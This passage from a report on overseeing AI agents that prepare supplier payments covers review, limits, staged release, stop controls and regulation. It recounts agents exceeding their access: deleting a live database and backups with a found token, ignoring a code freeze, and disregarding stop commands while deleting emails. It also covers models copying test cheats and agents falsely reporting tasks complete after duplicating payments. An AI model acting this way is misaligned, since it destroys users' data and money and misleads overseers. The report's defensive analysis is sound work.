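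These rates should not be applied directly to payment agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may behave differently, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Anthropic model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

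### Should the second reviewer be an AI?

An AI checker can compare all 2,000 payments with their source records every week without its attention fading, while a person with an hour can open 120. This is a strong argument for using one to find errors that are visible in the records, even if it misses more than the published tests suggest. A checker that caught only half of the ten errors would find five, while a person who opens 518 lines and catches 40% of the errors on them would find one on average.

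A matching program can do much of the same work more cheaply and predictably. The AI checker is more useful where records need interpretation, for example when an invoice describes services in different words from the order, or when a supplier's email disputes a delivery. In those cases the preparer and the checker are also most likely to share a misunderstanding. Using a model from another company may help, but the correlated-error studies give little reason to expect the two models to judge independently. Getting different information, for example by phoning the department that ordered the goods, is a more reliable way to make the check independent.

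An AI checker also repeats its mistakes. A fraudster who finds wording that gets a false invoice past the checker can use it again the next week, whereas two human reviewers might react differently to the same wording. Having a person check a random sample of the payments the AI passed offers some protection, provided that person does not know beforehand that the AI passed them.

Another objection is that a model cannot be held responsible for a loss. A company can make one employee responsible for the checker's instructions, its test results and any decision to switch it off. But that employee answers for how well the checker works in general, and the company still needs somebody to answer for the £3,000,000 batch. Defenders of AI checkers can reply that a signature is little protection if the person signing had no realistic chance of finding the errors. At Citigroup, the official assigned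 to check the $81 trillion entry was accountable but missed the error.

A company can settle part of this argument by giving its own seeded errors to the AI checker and the human reviewer separately, then counting how many of the checker's misses the person catches. If the share is as low as in Anthropic's test, where people stopped six of 116, the reviewer's time is better spent investigating the payments the checker flags and making enquiries outside the records than rereading the lines it has passed.

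## How should an approved batch be released?

A reviewer who reads all 2,000 payments and catches 40% of the errors still leaves an average of six wrong payments in the approved batch. The company can limit the damage by controlling how much money leaves at once and checking early results before sending the rest. How strict these controls should be depends mainly on whether the company could undo the action.

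### Actions that a company can and cannot undo

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Controls that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Yes, by discarding it | Ordinary review |
| Change to an internal record | Yes, if the system keeps the old value and nobody has acted on the new one | Count limit, saved copy of the old values |
| Message sent | No, it can only send a correction | Delay, small first group, rate limit |
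| Payment made | Only if the bank or the recipient returns the money | Value limits, holds, staged release, protection against paying twice |
| Data deleted | Only from a backup or within a recovery period | Delayed deletion, count limit, backups the agent cannot reach |

AWS similarly recommends sorting actions by risk and reversibility in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. An agent should carry out low-risk, reversible actions alone, inform an operator about medium-risk ones, and wait for approval of any that are high-risk or irreversible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring explicit authorisation for any action that no later action can reverse.

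Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified nearly a million agent actions and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. But almost half of those actions came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version, whereas every payment in a payment batch is hard to reverse.

### Limits on value, count and rate

Hard limits take no staff time until something exceeds them. For the invented batch, the company could ask its bank to refuse any payment above £100,000 and any weekly total above £3,500,000. Neither limit would stop the ten errors, but if someone added two zeros to a £1,500 payment, the bank would refuse the resulting £150,000. The weekly limit has to cover all batches together, or an agent could exceed it by splitting the payments into several files.

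A rate limit of 200 payments an hour would spread the batch of 2,000 over ten hours. If the release program malfunctioned and somebody stopped it after 30 minutes, about 100 payments would have gone out instead of the whole batch. Some US banks have begun to limit how long their agents can work and how much they can do, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*.

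Limits on the number of items matter most for system commands, since one command can affect thousands of machines. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a server cluster runs programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The AI classifier that checks commands in Anthropic's auto mode flagged them before they ran.

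A fixed rule, such as requiring a person's approval once a session has affected 20 pods, could have stopped the same shutdown without judging what the user wanted. Anthropic describes the incident briefly in a post promoting auto mode. The account is evidence that the checker can stop a mass shutdown, but not of how reliably it does so.

### Holds for new or changed recipients

A hold sets aside some payments while the rest of the batch proceeds. Its main purpose is to catch fraudulent changes of bank details. If 12 suppliers have changed their accounts since the last batch, and a clerk spends ten minutes phoning each one on the number already on file, the calls take two hours. A supplier who doesn't answer may be paid a day or two late.

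A rule that holds any payment to an account the company has never used for *that supplier* would catch all four swapped payments in the invented batch, provided the company had paid those suppliers correctly before. A rule that holds only payments to accounts the company has never paid would miss them, because all four accounts belong to known suppliers.

### Delayed execution and approvals that expire

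The company could also wait 24 hours between approval and release. The delay helps only if someone notices an error in that time, so the company should use it to send each department a list of the pending payments made on its behalf. The departments that ordered the two missing deliveries could then object before the company pays.

A delay before a deletion becomes permanent is valuable even if nobody uses it at first, because people usually notice quickly that their data have gone. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026 because one way of deleting it had no delay. Its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine task. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the database and its backups in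 nine seconds. The resulting outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews (2026).

Railway, which hosted the database, already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them through its website. But it deleted data immediately when a program sent the same request directly to its servers, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. The token also gave access to the customer's entire account, far more than the work required. PocketOS first restored a backup with significant gaps, but Railway later recovered all the data. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

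A payments company could make the same mistake by adding a delay to its approval screen but not to its API. The delay should come at the last step before the bank, because every payment has to pass through that step.

Waiting also creates a risk, because a batch that was correct on Monday may be wrong by Friday. Someone may have paid an urgent invoice by hand, or a supplier may have agreed to take back faulty goods. Approvals should therefore expire, perhaps after three days, and the matching program should check every line again just before release, which takes seconds. A batch whose approval expires must be reviewed again, so the time limit must be longer than any planned delay.

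### Paying 50 suppliers before the other 1,950

In a staged release, the company executes part of the batch and checks the result before executing the rest. Suppose it chooses 50 of the 2,000 payments at random and sends them on Tuesday. By the formula for a random sample, the group has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975^10) of containing at least one of the ten errors. The chance is much higher for a fault that affects many payments:

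| Fault | Payments affected | Chance that the first 50 include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The bank misreads every amount | 2,000 | 100% |
| A column in the supplier list has shifted | 300 | Over 99.9% |
| Payments to foreign banks have the wrong format | 40 | 64% |
| The ten unrelated errors | 10 | 22% |

Staged release is most useful for catching faults that arise after approval, which the reviewer could not have seen. A digest can prove that the release program is sending the approved file, but not that the bank will read it as intended. If the file gives amounts in pounds and the bank's software reads them as pence, a supplier owed £1,500 will receive £15. Releasing a first group of 50 payments would reveal the error after 50 underpayments instead of 2,000.

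The opposite mistake would raise the total of 50 payments from £75,000 to £7,500,000, more than twice the value of the whole batch. Staged release therefore still needs value limits.

The first group also has to be representative. If a cautious manager starts with the 50 smallest payments, these may all go to local suppliers, leaving payments to foreign suppliers untested. The company can choose most of the group at random and add a few payments of each unusual type.

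Some faults appear only when an agent handles the full volume of data. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait. It then deleted or archived hundreds of emails. The setup lacked a permission setting that prevented deletion without approval and relied only on an instruction that the agent could lose.

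Before sending the other 1,950 payments, the company must reconcile the first 50. A program should compare the amounts and accounts on the bank statement with the invoices and the supplier file, and a clerk can phone five of the suppliers to confirm that the money arrived. The calls might take 50 minutes, and waiting for the bank statement adds a day. An absence of complaints is not enough, because a supplier who expects payment on Friday will not call on Tuesday. The bank's confirmation is not enough either, because a bank will report a payment as successful even if it reaches a valid account belonging to the wrong company.

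The same method works for other batches. A company could run a command on one server before the other 299, or send 20 customer messages and read the replies before sending 2,000.

### A stop control that works

Yue could not stop her agent from her phone. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes screenshots in which she repeatedly told it to stop and it carried on. She had to run to the computer it was using and kill its processes.

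A declared freeze can fail in the same way. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. The agent could still change the live database, so the freeze was only an instruction. Removing the agent's write access would have enforced it.

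For payments, the stop control should disable the release program's credential at the bank. Anyone on the finance team should be able to use the control, but only the person who approved the batch should be able to restart the release. Using the control takes seconds, and without the rate limit the release program could send the whole batch before anyone has time to react.

Reuters reports that shutting down an agent can disrupt operations, so banks reviewing their "kill switches" are also testing backup processes for work such as loan processing and fraud detection. A payments team needs a tested way to pay wages and other urgent bills by hand, or it may hesitate to shut the agent down.

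### Testing a reversal before it is needed

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that payments, messages and deletions often cannot literally be undone, because their effects lie in systems the agent doesn't own. Only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any way to roll back an agent's actions, so a company should not assume that its agent software includes one.

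To test data recovery, the company can restore a backup to a spare server and time how long it takes. The backups need protection too, because in the PocketOS case the deletion request also reached them and made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. To test payment recalls, the company can send £1 to a cooperative supplier, ask the bank to recall it, and record who had to agree and how many days it took. Doing this twice a year might take a few hours. The manager would also see how little a recall can achieve if the recipient has spent the money or refuses to return it.

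A reversal also requires a list of what to reverse. If the company discovers that a warehouse employee falsified delivery records, it can find every payment that relied on them only if the system stored a link from each payment to its delivery record.

### When a batch fails halfway

Suppose the release program has made 1,200 payments and sends the next one, but the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment and its reply was lost. Sending the request again could therefore pay the supplier twice, while skipping it could leave the supplier unpaid.

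The standard solution is an idempotency key, a unique code attached to each payment. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The program can then resend the request until it gets an answer.

Checking the account before resending a payment can fail to prevent a duplicate if the first request is still on its way. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates unless the sender knows the longest time a request can take. A delayed payment looks the same as a lost one until it arrives, so any program that eventually resends lost payments will also resend some that are only slow.

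Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing and email. When only the confirmation was lost, leading models that had been told to act exactly once almost always checked first, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

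Leading models made fewer duplicates when they had no way to check the result (13%) than when they could look it up (about 30%). They usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but relied on an out-of-date result when they could.

Waiting longer before checking also reduced duplicates. When a delayed request always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes cut the duplicate rate from 61% to 1%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour cut it from 66% to 16%, but lengthened the average run from three simulated minutes to about 50. When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate across the faults Li tested fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

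Agents can also be confused about which key to use. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger versions of the model made no such mistakes. Still, choosing a key requires no judgement, so the release program should create one for each line and store it before sending anything.

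After the failure, the program should ask the bank for the status of every payment it has sent. It can then retry payment 1,201 with its original key and send the 799 unsent payments. If the existing approval has not expired, it can cover these lines, because the company approved one payment for each and none has been made yet. If the bank does not accept keys, the program should hold back payment 1,201 until a clerk has checked the bank statement and asked the bank whether the request is still pending. The supplier can probably wait a day for the £1,500.

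These keys would not catch the two invoices the company already paid last month, because each new batch has new keys. A key made from the supplier and invoice number might catch them, but only if the bank still had last month's keys on file.

The 1,200 completed payments can stand, because they do not depend on the rest. In other batches, the steps depend on each other. If an agent is moving customers to a new database by copying each record and then deleting the original, a failure between the steps can leave a customer in both places. Software engineers handle this with a method called a saga, which prepares an action to undo each step. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system that writes these undo actions before starting and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Undoing steps is harder when several agents work at once. If another agent has already updated a customer's address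 in the new database, deleting that copy would lose the update.

### Do these controls cancel the benefit of automation?

An agent that drafts 2,000 payments in an afternoon may seem pointless if the company takes three days to send them. Software teams also complain about approval delays. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt it may already have been more productive. AWS also warns that applying the same oversight to every action makes routine work very slow.

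The objection is weak for supplier payments because the agent mainly saves staff time, and a batch waiting overnight uses none. The phone calls for holds and for the first group would take about three hours a week, compared with more than 16 hours to read every line. If the agent prepares Friday's payments on Monday, suppliers will still be paid on time. Waiting costs the company money when a supplier offers a discount for immediate payment, so it could release those payments earlier.

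Badly chosen limits are a bigger problem. If an ordinary batch exceeds the weekly limit every month, staff will get used to raising the limit and may also raise it for a batch that is wrong. The company can avoid this by basing limits on a year of past batches and recording who changes them.

It can also reserve the strictest controls for the most important systems. After outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon planned "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the site, according to internal documents described in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the number of affected systems at about 335. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It attributes the one outage involving such a tool to human error, which its systems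 allowed to have a "broader impact than it should have". Limits and staged release would contain such an error whether a person or an agent made it.

The objection is much stronger when waiting is dangerous. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies struggle to fix them before attackers exploit them. In November 2026, outages hit Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and a communications system at the National Security Agency. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to badly implemented fixes (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a fix sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects.

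Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defended rushing out updates, saying that teams do not always have time to test each one fully. He compared the resulting outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. A three-day delay would be hard to justify for a flaw that attackers are already using. But a company could install the fix on a few representative machines and watch them for an hour before updating the rest. The other machines would be exposed for slightly longer, but the company might catch a faulty fix before it took down the whole network.

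## What do laws, supervisors and professional standards require?

A company whose agent prepares supplier payments can choose most of these controls itself. The EU AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight do not cover supplier payments. US law on company accounts covers payments, but it was written long before AI agents existed. Much of what financial supervisors have published about agents is guidance that firms are not legally obliged to follow.

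### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, the system's provider (roughly, the company that develops and sells it) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

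The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. A warning on the approval screen might meet that requirement without helping reviewers catch more errors. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues had a similar warning about their automatic tests and still left most of the silent errors unfixed.

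Article 14 does not list the records an overseer must see. Suppose an agent prepares 2,000 decisions on welfare benefits, and an official approves them in an hour from a one-page summary with a link to each file. The provider could argue that the links allow the official to interpret every decision. A regulator could reply that nobody can interpret 2,000 decisions in that time. The rules do not apply yet, so no court has had to choose between these readings.

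Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They remain free to organise their own staff. A bank can meet the duty to monitor the system by following the internal-governance rules that already apply to it under EU financial law. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has the training or time to do it.

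The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing their faces, voices or other features with a database. The European Commission gives the example of software that finds public figures in broadcasters' archives. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks that a person is who they claim to be.

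An AI checker cannot be one of the two because the article specifies "natural persons". The word "separately" also suggests that each person should decide without relying on the other's decision.

### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Apart from certain regulated products, an AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act only if its intended purpose is on a fixed list. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes deciding on public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and evaluating employees. Supplier payments and bookkeeping are not on it. An agent that sets staff bonuses from performance data would probably be covered, but one that only pays bonuses set by a manager probably would not.

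Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk AI system must have human oversight, and adding a reviewer does not change its classification. A provider can claim an exemption on several grounds, such as that the system performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the Commission would assess linked agents as a single system, so splitting the work on a benefit decision among several agents would not exempt the system if their combined output materially influences the decision.

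A vendor could also come under the rules unintentionally if it advertises an agent for any kind of office work and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. Under the draft guidelines, those uses would then count as part of the system's purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. An amending regulation signed on 8 July (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

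Every organisation in the EU that uses AI in its work, including a company with a payment agent, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Under the amended text, it does not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Training the person who approves the batches would help meet this duty, and the company would not have to test whether the training worked.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

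The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has written about AI risk in general and AI agents in particular. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB explains in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that MAS, in its AI risk-management guidelines, urges financial institutions to match their controls to their exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider how well a firm has followed them when it assesses that firm.

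Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published on 3 July 2026 with a group of banks and financial-technology companies, deals directly with AI agents. It covers actions such as payments, trading orders and credit approvals, according to Fintech News Singapore. Charltons Quantum says the framework is based on the premise that agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. SAFR therefore sets checkpoints where software compares a proposed action with the agent's mandate before execution and records the result. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) adds that SAFR defines how an institution brings in human oversight.

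For the invented batch, a checkpoint of this kind might let through any payment below £20,000 to an account on the supplier list and send the rest to a person. Under that mandate, it would let through all the small payments among the ten errors, including those for undelivered goods. To stop the payments for undelivered goods, the company would have to add a delivery check to the mandate.

SAFR does not oblige anyone to do this. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate what MAS may require later. Singapore also has a voluntary framework for agents outside finance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by IMDA, the government agency for digital industries. It has sections on making people accountable for agents and designing meaningful oversight.

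### US brokers and banks

FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, has a binding rule on transaction review that predates AI agents. Rule 3110 requires a registered principal, a licensed supervisor at the firm, to review all transactions in the firm's securities business and document the review in writing. The supervisor does not have to examine each one in detail. A firm may use a risk-based system that directs attention to the transactions most likely to break the rules. Rule 3120 requires firms to test their supervisory procedures and report the results to senior management every year.

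In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the process. The report created no new legal duties, but a broker that lets an agent prepare trades still has to follow Rule 3110.

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, likewise write that companies in general do not reduce their legal obligations by handing work to an agent. They report that FINRA and the federal banking agencies increasingly expect firms to deal with unauthorised actions, mishandled data and inadequate supervision. They recommend regularly testing powerful agents under realistic and hostile conditions, including testing whether the agents defer to human approval. An agent could pass that test even if its reviewer approves actions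 without looking at them.

### Would a signature on a summary satisfy an auditor?

US securities law requires listed companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". The same provision requires them to compare recorded assets with actual ones at reasonable intervals, which is a form of reconciliation. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on them.

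The PCAOB's standards set out how those auditors should test a control. In many controls, a manager examines figures and follows up anything unusual, and the auditor has to find out whether the manager does this. In 2013 the PCAOB's staff warned that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review works. For the invented batch, the auditor would want to know which lines and reports the finance manager examined, what questions the manager raised and how the company resolved them.

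The review must also be precise enough to detect errors that matter. If the manager investigates a batch only when its total differs from the forecast by more than £100,000, the review cannot detect any of the ten errors. Only the duplicates and undelivered goods affect the total, and at the average payment size they change it by about £6,000.

Finally, the manager's information must be reliable. The PCAOB requires auditors who use company-produced information to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and to judge whether it is detailed enough. A company would struggle to show that a summary meets these requirements if an agent writes it anew each week. Totals that a program always calculates the same way are much easier to test.

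*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026) covers almost exactly this situation. It is guidance from COSO, a private body funded by five accounting and auditing associations, and it applies COSO's internal control framework, which most US listed companies use to assess their controls, to AI. If an AI matches journal entries to their documents and management approves the posting "using only the AI output", the guidance treats the company as relying on the AI. The company then has to meet the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting, which includes documenting the prompt, settings and model version, justifying how it chose its samples and showing how it resolved exceptions.

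Under this definition, the company is not relying on the AI if an employee repeats the matching for all the items or a sample and documents the work. The evidence can then be proportionately less extensive. This gives a lot of weight to a small sample. If an employee rechecked 60 lines of the invented batch, the sample would probably include none of the ten errors, but the company could claim that it no longer relied on the agent's output.

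Other parts of the COSO guidance are stricter. Emett recommends separating the people who configure an AI from those who review its output, and periodically evaluating how well people operate a control. A company could use seeded errors for these evaluations. The guidance also suggests comparing the outputs of independent AI models, though the models' mistakes often overlap.

A clean audit opinion is not evidence that individual payments are right. Auditors look for misstatements large enough to mislead investors, so they could accept the company's controls and still leave all ten errors in place. Ten payments of average size total £15,000, or 0.5% of the batch. Ten such payments every week would total £780,000 a year out of £156 million. Whether that is material depends on the size of the company.

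### NIST's controls for computer systems

NIST, the US standards agency, includes separation of duties in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under control AC-5, an organisation identifies and documents the duties it needs to divide among individuals, then defines access permissions that support the division. Because the organisation chooses the duties, AC-5 does not itself require anyone to separate preparing a payment from approving it.

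A stricter option in the catalogue, dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve a chosen command or action before it takes effect. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, but they decide where dual authorisation is needed. Private companies can use any part of the catalogue voluntarily, and government contracts require some of them to use it.

The catalogue also requires organisations to assess whether their controls work as intended and produce the desired outcome. For an approval step, that could reasonably include measuring how many bad actions the approver stops. However, an assessor might only check that the permissions are set correctly.

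Both controls refer to people, which leaves open how they apply to an agent. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying software agents and authorising what they do. In it, NIST proposes a project and asks for comments, so the paper adds no requirements for now.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Legal force | Does it require a person? | Does it specify what they must see? | Does it require proof that the review works? |
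|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding on high-risk systems, from December 2027 for listed uses | Yes | Only in general terms | Providers must document that the design allows oversight |
| SAFR | None | No, it proposes when to involve one | No binding requirement | No binding requirement |
| FINRA Rules 3110 and 3120 | Binding on brokers | Yes | No, firms write their own procedures | Firms must test their procedures |
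| US accounting law and PCAOB standards | Binding on listed companies and their auditors | Not for each transaction | Reliable and sufficiently detailed information, if the auditor relies on the review | Yes, as far as material errors are concerned |
| COSO guidance | None | In proportion to risk | More than the AI's output, or stricter records | Recommends evaluating reviewers |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on federal agencies | Divides duties among people | No | Organisations must assess whether controls work |

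The AI Act and Rule 3110 most clearly require a person to be involved, but they largely let companies decide what that person sees. The accounting rules let a company authorise payments by general policy instead of approving each one, but an auditor who relies on someone's review must find evidence that it could catch a material error. None of the binding texts sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

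### Should a company have to show that a checkpoint works?

Pan argues in The Business Times that a bank should be able to name the risk each human checkpoint is meant to reduce and find out whether it does. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while usage of the AI model made up 20% to 25%. Pan would keep human review for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new recipient, and would gather evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems and where they only add delay. The argument does not depend on Pan's connection to MongoDB, which sells software to companies that build AI systems and benefits if those systems are cheaper to run.

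Counting how often reviewers intervene would be a poor way to gather that evidence. Suppose a reviewer opens 60 random lines of each weekly batch and notices 40% of the errors on them. If every batch contains ten errors, there is about a 30% chance that the reviewer will find nothing in ten weeks, while 100 wrong payments go out. A manager could then conclude that the agent makes no mistakes and the review is unnecessary. Adding known errors to the batches would help show whether the reviewer finds nothing because the agent is good or because the review is ineffective.

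Pan concedes that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. Somebody has to be able to explain to a supplier, a court or the board why the company made a payment. A manager who must sign for £3,000,000 may also insist on better delivery records before the agent runs, and that benefit would not appear in a count of rejected lines. Some rules and contracts require a particular professional to make the decision, as the health plans in the Cigna case did, and a company cannot drop that person even if a test shows software catches more errors.

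Accountability does not always require a signature on each batch. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify that they have evaluated its controls, and they do so without approving individual payments. A company could likewise make one executive answerable for the matching program, the limits and the sampling. However, an executive who answers for a year of payments is less likely to ask about this week's batch than a manager who signed it.

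A signature that only assigns accountability is defensible if the company does not also count it as a check for errors. The finance manager could spend two minutes accepting responsibility for the batch while the company relies on the matching program, the random sample and the phone calls to find mistakes. However, an executive or auditor who reads "approved by finance manager" months later may wrongly assume that the manager read the payments. To prevent this, the approval record can state what the manager examined, for example the totals, the exception list and 60 of the 2,000 lines.
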